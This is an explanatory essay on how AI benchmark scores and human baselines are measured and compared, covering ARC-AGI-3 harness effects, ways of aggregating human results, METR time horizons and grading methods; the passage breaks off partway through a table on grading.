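The harness determines how much an agent can remember, which has a very large effect on ARC-AGI-3 scores. In September 2026, ARC Prize published scores for GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness carries forward only the visible notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which summarises the older parts of a long conversation.

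| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the run that scored 62.7%.

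OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh after every move because the harness discarded its reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so the change narrowed the model's gap to the average tester from about 35 points to about 10.

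The 48% is OpenAI's own estimate, but a figure far below 100% is plausible. In ARC Prize's records, people solved the public games in only 145 of 342 attempts. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. This is a good reason to use the Standard harness to compare models with one another, but a weaker one for comparing models with people. The testers had no scratch pad, but they did remember their thinking from one move earlier, and nobody would consider a test fair if it took that memory away. The Provider Adapter is therefore closer to the human conditions on memory. The foundation's objection to specialised harnesses is also weaker here, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in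 its ordinary products and did not design them around these games.

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. This is strong evidence that it can learn these games in fewer moves than a typical successful player, although only Astra had unlimited thinking time.

Comparisons between models are misleading when the scores come from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Scores in the official tests still rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the benchmark's release, had scored 0.50%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% in July.

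Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims to have raised Opus 5's score to 99.95% with its own harness. The foundation does not normally verify results from outside harnesses. If Strands Agents used the public games, its score isn't comparable to the official 30.16%, which comes from considerably harder private games.

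## From individual attempts to a human score

After people attempt a benchmark's tasks, researchers have to turn the results into a human score. Several methods are reasonable, and their scores can differ by tens of points. Researchers also need to estimate how much the score would change with different people or tasks.

### Several scores from the same attempts

In this invented example, five people each try five tasks once.

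| Person | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | success | success | failure | failure | 60% |
| B | success | success | failure | success | failure | 60% |
| C | success | failure | failure | failure | failure | 20% |
| D | success | success | success | success | failure | 80% |
| E | success | failure | failure | failure | success | 40% |

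The mean is 52%, because 13 of the 25 attempts succeeded. The median person scored 60% and the best person 80%. If a task counts as solved when at least two people solved it, the score is 80% (four of the five tasks). If one person is enough, the score is 100%. Taking the best result on each task also gives 100%.

An agent that completes 70% of these tasks scores above the mean and the median but below the other figures, so a headline could truthfully place it either above or below "human performance".

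The human figure comparable with an agent's pass@1 is the mean over people's single attempts, which is 52% here. The median shows whether the agent beats at least half of the people, and the best person's score matters to an employer who can identify that person in advance. The share of tasks that anyone solved is useful for checking that the tasks are possible, but it measures performance only if a whole team tries every task and somebody can recognise the right answer. Programmers can sometimes do this by running tests. Only person E solved task 5, and without such a test the team would not know to choose E's answer over those of the other four.

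Figures based on the best attempt also depend on the size of the panel. The best of n people picked at random will on average be better than a fraction n/(n + 1) of the population, which is 67% for two people, 75% for three and 91% for ten. *TasteVal*, for example, used the experts' best attempt at each task as its baseline, so recruiting more experts would probably have made the models look worse.

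ARC Prize originally compared agents on each level of ARC-AGI-3 with the second-best player, but later switched to the median player among those who finished the level. Suppose four people finish in 20, 30, 45 and 60 moves. The second-best result is 30 moves, and the median is 45 because ARC Prize takes the slower of the two middle results when the number of players is even. Under the benchmark's squared scoring rule, an agent that needs 45 moves gets (30/45)², or 44%, against the second-best player and 100% against the median. ARC Prize says that this change and a higher cap on scores for single levels together changed scores by about half a percentage point, which is about as large as the best model's score at the time, 0.50%.

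### Why a group can solve almost everything

If attempts are independent, the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, also gives the chance that at least one of k people solves a task. With p = 0.6, this is:

- k = 1: 60%
- k = 2: 1 − 0.4² = 84%
- k = 5: 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99%

Five people who each fail 40% of the time could therefore solve nearly every task between them.

Independence means that one person's failure gives no information about whether the next person will fail. This is rarely true, mainly because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose people have a 90% chance on half of the tasks and a 30% chance on the rest. The average is still 60%, but two people now solve only 75% of the tasks between them, and five people solve 92%. People with the same training may also make the same mistake, and an ambiguous instruction can mislead everyone who reads it. When one person makes all k attempts, they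 may also learn from a failure or get stuck on the same wrong idea.

Human results on ARC-AGI-1 show how wrong the assumption can be. Each task in this benchmark and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of ARC-AGI-1, assigned about ten online participants to each task and gave them three attempts. For 98.8% of the tasks, at least one participant found the solution. But people averaged 64.2% on the benchmark's public evaluation tasks, according to ARC Prize's launch announcement for ARC-AGI-2 (2025).

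If ten people each had an independent 64.2% chance of solving each task, all ten would fail on only 0.0035% of tasks, or about 0.03 of the 800 tasks in the public dataset. The actual share of unsolved tasks was 1.2%, or about ten tasks, which means that a few tasks were too hard for almost everyone. The comparison is rough because the 64.2% covers only half of the tasks, but that can't explain such a large difference.

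### ARC-AGI-2's human panel

For *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people from varied occupations in 90-minute sessions in a conference room. Each person received $115 to $150 per session plus $5 for each task solved. The tests produced at least five figures that could each be called the human score.

| Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 60% | Average score on the semi-private evaluation tasks, with two tries per task |
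| 62% | Successful attempts at all 1,848 candidate test grids, including many that the researchers later dropped |
| 66% | Successful attempts at test grids, after the researchers had selected the final tasks |
| 75% | Successful attempts after selection, aggregated by task |
| 100% | Share of tasks that at least two people solved |

The rise from 62% to 66% is unsurprising because the selection removed tasks that people found too hard. Weighting may explain part of the difference between 66% and 75%. Suppose two people try an easy task and both succeed, while ten people try a hard task and four succeed. Six of the twelve attempts (50%) succeed, but the average of the two tasks' success rates is 70%.

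The average also depends on what counts as an attempt. Chollet and colleagues counted any task that a person viewed for more than five seconds, so someone who looked briefly at a difficult puzzle and moved on to an easier one added a failure to the average. Because sessions had a fixed length and each solution earned $5, skipping hard tasks made financial sense. The averages may therefore understate what people could do if they had to persist.

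The 100% describes how the researchers selected the tasks. They removed evaluation tasks that fewer than two people had solved, so every remaining task was bound to meet the standard. It is good evidence that the tasks are possible, but weak evidence that they are easy. ARC Prize reports that about nine or ten people attempted each task on average. The chance that at least two of k independent people succeed is:

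1 − (1 − p)^k − kp(1 − p)^(k−1)

If only one person in five can solve a task and ten people try it, this probability is 62%. A task that most people fail could therefore easily get into the benchmark.

The 60% average is the best of the five figures to compare with an agent's evaluation score. It is not quite a human pass@1, because both people and AI systems had two tries at each task, which ARC Prize allows because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous. The 60% is therefore comparable with an agent's score under the same two-try rule. A comparison with pass@1 would require the share of people who were right on their first try, which must be 60% or lower. To get the agent's equivalent of the 100%, an evaluator would run the agent about ten times and count the tasks it solved at least twice.

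The choice between these figures can reverse a conclusion. In ARC Prize's launch table, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1. The average person scored 64.2%, and the panel, on the two-person criterion, scored 98%. The model was about 11 points ahead of the average person and 22 points behind the panel. (The human figures come from the public evaluation tasks and o3's from the semi-private ones, so differences in difficulty may have affected both gaps.)

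An older human baseline for ARC-AGI-1 would have made o3 look even worse. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people attempted the private evaluation tasks, individually scoring 97% and 98% and together solving every task. Both were evidently much better than the average participant. Chollet and colleagues list the lack of reliable human testing data among ARC-AGI-1's limitations.

### One engineer and 25 tasks

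Even with the right statistic, a small study may not settle whether agents or people perform better. *FDE-BENCH* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can deploy software, which means turning an application's code into a running, monitored system. Seven models attempted 136 tasks. The best, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 75.0%, while 92.6% were completed by at least one model. Pooling results therefore inflates scores for agents as well as people.

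For a human comparison, one practising junior engineer who had not helped to build the benchmark attempted 25 of the tasks. The engineer directed Claude Sonnet 5 through Claude Code, with web search switched off. The engineer solved 23 tasks (92%), and Sonnet 5 working alone in the benchmark's own harness solved 18 (72%). The results for individual tasks follow from these totals and the number of tasks on which the outcomes differed:

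| | Agent succeeded | Agent failed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer succeeded | 17 | 6 |
| Engineer failed | 1 | 1 |

The engineer and the agent had the same result on 18 tasks, so only the other seven help show which was better. The engineer won six of those seven.

A sign test measures how surprising that split would be if the two were equally good. Each of the seven tasks would then be like a coin toss, and there would be 2⁷ = 128 equally likely patterns of wins. The engineer wins all seven in one pattern and exactly six in seven patterns, so the chance of at least six wins is 8/128. The agent could just as easily have been the one ahead, so a two-sided test doubles this:

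2 × (1 + 7) / 2⁷ = 0.125

Two equally good competitors would produce a split at least this uneven one time in eight (a probability of 0.125). By the usual threshold of 0.05, the result is too weak to rule out luck. The engineer and the agent may still differ in ability, since the observed gap is 20 points and a study of this size could easily miss a real difference. If the same pattern had continued over 50 tasks, with the engineer winning 12 of 14, the probability would have been 0.013.

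The calculation also treats the seven tasks as independent. Ding and colleagues group their 136 tasks into 14 families by shared structure, and they compare models with a test that keeps each family together. Doing the same here could weaken the human result. If the engineer's six wins came in pairs from three families and the agent's win came from a fourth, there would be only four coin tosses, and the value would rise to 0.25.

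More tasks would reduce the role of luck, but they would not show why the engineer did better. The agent had four basic tools, a limit of about 40 tool calls on most tasks, and 20 to 35 minutes. The engineer had Claude Code, and Ding and colleagues did not log how long the work took. They acknowledge that the comparison does not separate the effect of human judgement from that of a richer harness. A third set of runs, with Sonnet 5 in Claude Code and no engineer, would help to do so. If Sonnet 5 also solved 23 tasks in those runs, there would be little sign that the engineer had added anything.

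The test also does not show how other engineers would do, because it measures chance variation across tasks for one person. The paper's abstract calls the exercise a case study, which is more accurate than the main text's label, "human baseline".

### Three researchers and 140 tasks

In *SlackBench*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested more people on more tasks. The benchmark has 140 questions about a simulated research group whose work is scattered across chat messages, code and documents. Three researchers who had not helped build the benchmark worked in the same environment as the agents and could use AI tools such as Claude Code. Their overall accuracy was 84.5%, with a 95% interval of 77.0% to 92.0%. The best agent, Google's Gemini 4 Argon in the Antigravity harness, scored 80.25%.

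| Type of question | Tasks | Researchers | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 58 | 91% | 70.7% |
| Recognising unanswerable questions | 48 | 90% | 90.3% |
| Writing summaries | 14 | 82% | 76.7% |
| Inferring people's circumstances | 20 | 75% | 83.3% |
| **Average, types weighted equally** | | **84.5%** | **80.25%** |
| **Average, tasks weighted equally** | 140 | **87.5%** | **79.8%** |

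The last row is recalculated from the rows above it. Li and colleagues weight the four types of question equally, so the 14 summaries count as much as the 58 searches. Weighting every task equally instead widens the human lead from about 4 points to nearly 8. Weighting the types equally makes sense if each is equally important at work, while weighting the tasks equally makes sense if the benchmark's mix resembles a real workload. Neither average shows that the agent was about 20 points behind on searching and 8 points ahead on inferring circumstances.

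The best agent's score of 80.25% lies inside the human interval, but that isn't enough to show that the agent has caught up. Its score is uncertain too, and both sides faced the same questions, so a better method is to calculate the gap between their scores and an interval for that gap. Most of the other agents scored below 66%, well outside the human interval, and Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to "most frontier agents".

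A 95% interval should contain the true score in about 95% of studies done the same way, so its meaning depends on whether those studies would use new people, new tasks or both. Li and colleagues calculated their interval with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data, but they don't say whether they redrew the people, the tasks or both.

A rough calculation suggests that they redrew only the tasks. If each of the n tasks of one type has a single human result, and the accuracy is p, the variance of that accuracy is p(1 − p)/n. Adding the variances for the four types, taking the square root and dividing by four gives a standard error of 3.8 points. The resulting 95% interval is 84.5 ± 7.5, or 77.0% to 92.0%, which is exactly the published range. The match could be a coincidence, especially as summaries can earn partial marks. If it isn't, the interval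 shows how much the score might change with new questions, but not how much it might change with three other researchers.

### Why more tasks cannot replace more people

Variation between people and variation between tasks affect a human score separately. Suppose that m people each attempt the same n tasks. The variance of their average score is approximately:

σ²(people)/m + σ²(tasks)/n + σ²(residual)/(mn)

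Here σ²(people) measures how much people differ in overall skill, and σ²(tasks) measures how much tasks differ in difficulty. The residual covers everything else, such as a person's luck on a particular task or knowledge of it. Adding tasks shrinks the second and third terms but leaves the first unchanged. If the three people happen to be unusually good, adding 1,000 tasks only gives a more precise estimate of how good those three are.

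The standard errors below assume standard deviations of 10 points between people, 25 between tasks and 30 for the residual. These values are invented but plausible for a benchmark on which people average about 80%.

| People | Tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 140 | 6.3 points |
| 3 | 1,400 | 5.8 points |
| 12 | 140 | 3.7 points |

In this example, using ten times as many tasks barely reduces the standard error, while using four times as many people cuts it by more than 40%. With three people, the standard error cannot fall below 5.8 points, however many tasks they attempt.

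To include both sources of uncertainty, researchers can resample over people and tasks together:

1. Draw m people at random from the m who took part, allowing the same person to appear more than once.
2. Draw n tasks in the same way. If the benchmark reports separate types of task, draw within each type, and if it has families of related tasks, draw whole families.
3. Calculate the human score from the results of the drawn people on the drawn tasks.
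4. Calculate the agent's score on the same drawn tasks, redrawing its runs if it has several, and record the gap.
5. Repeat this thousands of times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the gaps is the interval.

Step 4 uses the same tasks for both sides, so an unusually easy draw raises both scores and mostly cancels out.

The bootstrap works poorly with very few people, and the only remedy is to recruit more. With three people, one draw in nine consists of the same person three times, and the bootstrap underestimates the variance between people by a third on average. With one person, every draw is that person, so it would show no variation between engineers in Ding and colleagues' study.

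Resampling only the tasks is legitimate when the claim concerns only the people tested. A company that wants to know whether an agent outperforms its own three analysts does not need to account for how other analysts would perform, but anyone making a claim about "human experts" does.

### What a report should state

Readers can judge these choices only if researchers report them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. They developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The standard sets a minimum for each item and further requirements for full credit. Its three items on human baselines would suit almost any field:

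| Subject | Minimum | Further details |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | How many took part and their qualifications, including experts' fields and their education or experience | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely sampling bias |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |
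| Test conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent on a typical question, and any problems during testing |

McCaslin and colleagues want all of this in the report on the model, even if another organisation ran the human study and published the details elsewhere. If there is no human baseline, they ask developers to explain why and to offer another point of comparison.

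Some of these details cannot be recovered later. Ding and colleagues disclose a good deal about their engineer, including the job, the AI model and the lack of web access, but nobody can now report how long the engineer spent on each task. Such details can affect a decision in a safety evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues warn that people with too little time, poor tools or weak incentives will produce a baseline that is too low, which can make a model seem more dangerous than it is.

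McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative summary statistics for models in most cases, because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. They also ask developers to use the same metrics for people and models wherever possible. If a report compares a model's best run with the average expert's score, the two figures differ in both who was tested and which statistic was used, so the report should also give the model's average and the best expert's score.

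The standard should require more on uncertainty. It lets evaluators choose the measure, so a report could comply with an interval that accounts only for variation between tasks, even if only two or three people took part. Reports should state what the researchers resampled and how they weighted the tasks. Ideally, they would also publish each person's result on each task, with names removed. A study with three people and 140 tasks would have at most 420 results, which readers could use to calculate the mean, median or best score per task and estimate the uncertainty themselves.

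## Human working time as a measure of task difficulty

A human score applies only to the benchmark it was measured on. An agent that scores 90% on easy puzzles, matching people, may be less capable than one that scores 40% on hard engineering tasks, where people do better. Human working time provides a common scale by using the time skilled people need for a task as a proxy for its difficulty. An agent's time horizon expresses its ability in the same units.

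METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the best-known version of this method. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) applied it to 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take between one minute and 30 hours. The other seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench.

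### From timings to a time horizon

The method has five steps:

1. Time skilled people on the tasks. METR's baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can.
2. Combine the successful times for each task into one figure, using the geometric mean. If two people finish in 40 and 160 minutes, the task counts as √(40 × 160) = 80 minutes long, while the ordinary average would be 100. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts agents' success better.
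3. Run each agent several times on each task (about eight times in the original study) and count each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, success means reaching a threshold that represents human performance.
4. Fit a curve of the agent's success against the logarithm of human time. METR gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so that large families don't dominate.
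5. Find the human time at which the curve passes through 50%. This is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The curve in step 4 is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

- P is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds on a task in one run.
- t is the length of the task in skilled human working time.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as t.
- β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

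METR estimates h and β for each agent from that agent's results. When a task's length t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. Because the formula uses base-2 logarithms, each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), by β. Going from one minute to two therefore lowers the log-odds as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

### An example with Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These two values determine the slope. At 80% success the log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, so:

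β = ln 4 / (log2 289 − log2 27) = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41

For a two-hour task, t is 120 minutes, and log2 289 − log2 120 is about 1.27. Multiplying this by β gives 0.51, so:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.51)) ≈ 0.63

The same calculation gives the predicted success at other lengths:

| Length of task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
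| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The curve is quite flat. An agent with a horizon of nearly five hours would still fail more than a third of two-hour tasks, but would complete a third of tasks that take a person two working days. According to the formula, someone who needs 95% reliability would have to keep to tasks of about two minutes, but Kwa and colleagues consider their set of tasks too small to measure horizons at such high success rates.

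The 289-minute estimate is very uncertain. METR's 95% interval runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes (about 21 hours). One reason is that few tasks fall in the relevant range. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range through which the leading models' horizons moved in 2025.

### What happens to failed attempts

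The baseliners made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and succeeded in 286 of them, or 51%. METR leaves the failures out when it calculates how long a task is.

Kwa and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to agents. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up on tasks that seemed within their abilities. The pay scheme encouraged giving up, because people could often expect to earn more by guessing quickly or moving to another task than by persisting.

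Dropping failed human attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose five people try a task. Two finish, in three and four hours, and the other three are still stuck after eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is about 3.5 hours, although a typical member of the group needs more than eight. An agent that solves this task gets credit for only 3.5 hours of work, so its time horizon is underestimated. Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be worst on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of human attempts succeed.

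Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners themselves, treating people's failures the same way as agents' failures. The result was about 90 minutes, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of 110 minutes on the same suite. This is only weak evidence that o3 was better than professional engineers, because Kwa and colleagues think the incentives made the human figure artificially low.

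The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how much depends on those incentives. It defines an agent's horizon as the task length at which the agent's success curve crosses the human one. With METR's human data, the curves for Opus 4.5 cross at an absurd 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If people with better incentives had done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the curves would cross at 35.9 minutes. Such a comparison is of little use until researchers collect human results under incentives that reward persistence.

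Even the time recorded for a successful attempt includes more than the work itself. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The times for short tasks therefore partly reflect the length of the instructions.

### Estimates in place of timings

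When a task has no successful human attempt to time, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes after consulting an expert. The original study used such estimates for 21 of its 169 tasks.

In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but the number of those with measured human times fell from six to five (METR, 2026). The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an independent reanalysis of METR's data, reports that 29% of task lengths across the whole suite are estimates.

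METR estimates how long a task takes humans when it asked nobody to attempt the task, when nobody chose to, or when nobody succeeded. Long tasks are prone to all three problems. If half of attempts succeed, getting three usable times for an eight-hour task takes about six attempts, or up to 48 hours of skilled work. Doing this for all 31 long tasks could take nearly 1,500 hours, compared with 2,529 hours for all the human attempts in the original study. RE-Bench avoids the difficulty by giving people a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so its eight-hour figure does not show how long anyone needed to reach a given result.

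In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) compared earlier estimates with later timings for tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, as far as the timings could establish it. An estimate of eight hours is therefore compatible with anything from two hours to 32. A single timed attempt is only somewhat better, with 80% within a factor of three. Averaging helps, and on METR's assumptions four successful attempts would bring the factor down to about 1.6. (The experts' average error in *APEX-Agents* was much smaller, but an average may hide large errors on individual tasks.)

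With random errors of this size, the tasks with the longest estimates will include many that METR has overestimated, so an agent that solves a task estimated at 20 hours may have done something that takes a person eight. METR's rough correction would lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out a true reduction anywhere between zero and 60%. The correction also doesn't account for the failed attempts, which bias the horizon downward.

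### Outside contractors and repository maintainers

People's working time also depends on how well they already know the material. Kwa and colleagues tested this with five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, one of which they split into two tasks. They compared the staff who maintained the repository with outside contractors from the baseliner pool. Four of the six tasks have times for both groups:

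| Task | Maintainers | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.5 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 |
| Issue 11 | under 5 minutes | 93 minutes | about 19 |

Issue 11 involved adding simple comments to ten Python files. The maintainers found it the easiest issue, but a contractor needed 93 minutes, and the result still had small flaws. The gap on issue 8 is probably larger than the table shows, because the contractor's solution needed further changes before the maintainers could accept it.

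The agents' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. OpenAI's o1 model had a horizon of about 39 minutes on METR's other tasks, so it should have done well on the five tasks that took maintainers 20 minutes or less. It averaged above 0.8 out of 1 on two of them and scored zero on the other three. None of the three models tested completed issue 11 in about 30 runs between them. The sample is tiny, however, and Kwa and colleagues noticed that contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools the repository used, while agents knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

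The choice of group could change a horizon substantially. If one group takes r times as long as another on every task, using its times multiplies every t in the formula by r, which also multiplies h by r and leaves the slope unchanged. Converting Opus 4.5's 289 minutes from contractors' to maintainers' time, by dividing by the table's ratios of 5.5 to 18.6, would give a horizon of about 53 to 16 minutes. These figures illustrate the possible size of the effect and should not replace METR's. METR designed its benchmark tasks to need little background knowledge, so familiarity would presumably save less time on them than on a repository's internal issues.

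A constant ratio would change the level of the horizons but not their growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of leading models doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, ratios of 5.5 to 18.6 correspond to a delay of 17 to 29 months.

The ratio may not be constant, however. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes from open-source projects, includes estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while two estimated at one to four hours took them between two and three hours each. Unfamiliarity with the code apparently added a lot of time to the short fixes but little to the long ones.

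The kind of human time used affects the trend in time horizons as well as their level, because weaker models' horizons depend more on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of about 70 days using the SWE-bench Verified estimates of human time, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suggest that the difference in human times may explain the faster growth. A forecast based on time horizons therefore has to use the same kind of human time throughout.

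### The series up to 2026

These are some of METR's 50% horizons from January 2026, calculated with Time Horizon 1.1:

| Model | Horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |

METR's time horizon estimate rose from 289 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and from 138 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, largely because METR had changed the tasks. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. As a result, the estimated doubling time of time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. For the period since 2024, the doubling time on the new suite was 89 days.

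In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had made the slopes too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the higher values in the table are probably somewhat too large. The corrected 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes.

On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the series, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The same day, it posted a warning on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that tracks the series, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Mythos is the last model in the series that Nguyen and Fithian reproduced in October.

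Values become unreliable at this level because the suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours. To locate a 50% point accurately, researchers need many tasks that the agent fails about half the time. Without them, the horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve at shorter lengths, which sometimes produces perverse results. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The fitted curve started higher but dropped more steeply, so it reached 50% sooner. Leaving out the publicly available tasks instead cut the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on the five RE-Bench tasks.

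Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also represent unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks is for 26 AI models and compared this with human time. Difficulty rises with human time over most of the range but hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their results mainly affect models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so they have little bearing on the most recent part of the series.

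### Why an eight-hour horizon does not cover every eight-hour job

An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours may nearly always complete some eight-hour tasks and never complete others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR reports that on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, near GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. In 83% of cases, an agent's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with an expected 60% or so if human time determined the chance of success.

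Human time is only one influence on difficulty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, notes that some simple spatial reasoning problems are quick for people but hard for AI, while AI can quickly do other tasks that would take people an extremely long time. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of work in desktop applications, two annotators recorded how long each task would take a skilled user. The benchmark found that 76.3% of the tasks over two hours were hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of those under 30 minutes, partly because agents had trouble reading the screen and operating the controls.

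Few benchmarks allow a similar check. *The Horizon Gap (2026)*, a survey of research on agents and long tasks, examined the papers behind about 15 well-known agent benchmarks. Only the paper for GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark, gave clear human times for each difficulty level. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a horizon measured on software work is a poor estimate of the horizon in law or accounting.

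Even in software, eight hours of a baseliner's work differs from eight hours of an employee's. METR compares its baseliners to new hires or freelance contractors, who lack the background that makes established employees fast. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear goals and automatic scoring, they don't involve working with other people, and very few penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, and METR has since found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

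Readers also can't infer from the curve how an agent's risk of failure changes during a long task. Ord suggested that agents might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and the 80% horizon would be about a third as long. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, far above METR's estimate of 27. Ord concluded in 2026 that the chance of failing in each minute probably declines as a task goes on.

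*Within-task hazards of AI agents (2026)* argues that the curve cannot support that conclusion either. An agent might have a constant failure rate that is high on one kind of task and low on another. Its average success rate would drop quickly at short task lengths, as it fails the first kind, and slowly at greater lengths, where nearly all its successes are on the second kind. The combined curve looks as if the agent becomes more dependable the longer it works, although its failure rate never changes within any task. Researchers need repeated runs on the same tasks to tell these explanations apart.

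## Grading expert and agent work by one standard

Every success rate and time horizon depends on how researchers define success. They mainly use four methods to grade work from both experts and agents: automatic tests, rubrics (lists of criteria), blind side-by-side judgement and professional examination. Each method can favour experts or agents even when both have the same grader.

| Method | What goes in | Who decides | Which side it can favour |
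|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Finished work that a program can check, usually code | Whoever wrote the tests | Agents, if the tests miss faults that a colleague would reject. People, if the tests depend on details of one human solution. |
| Rubric | Finished work and a list of criteria | Whoever writes the criteria, and the person or model that applies them | Agents, if work can meet every criterion and still be poor. People, if the criteria follow one expert's approach. |
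| Blind side-by-side judgement | A request and two unlabelled pieces of work | Experts in the field | Whichever side's work looks more polished. People, if graders recognise AI work and dislike it. |
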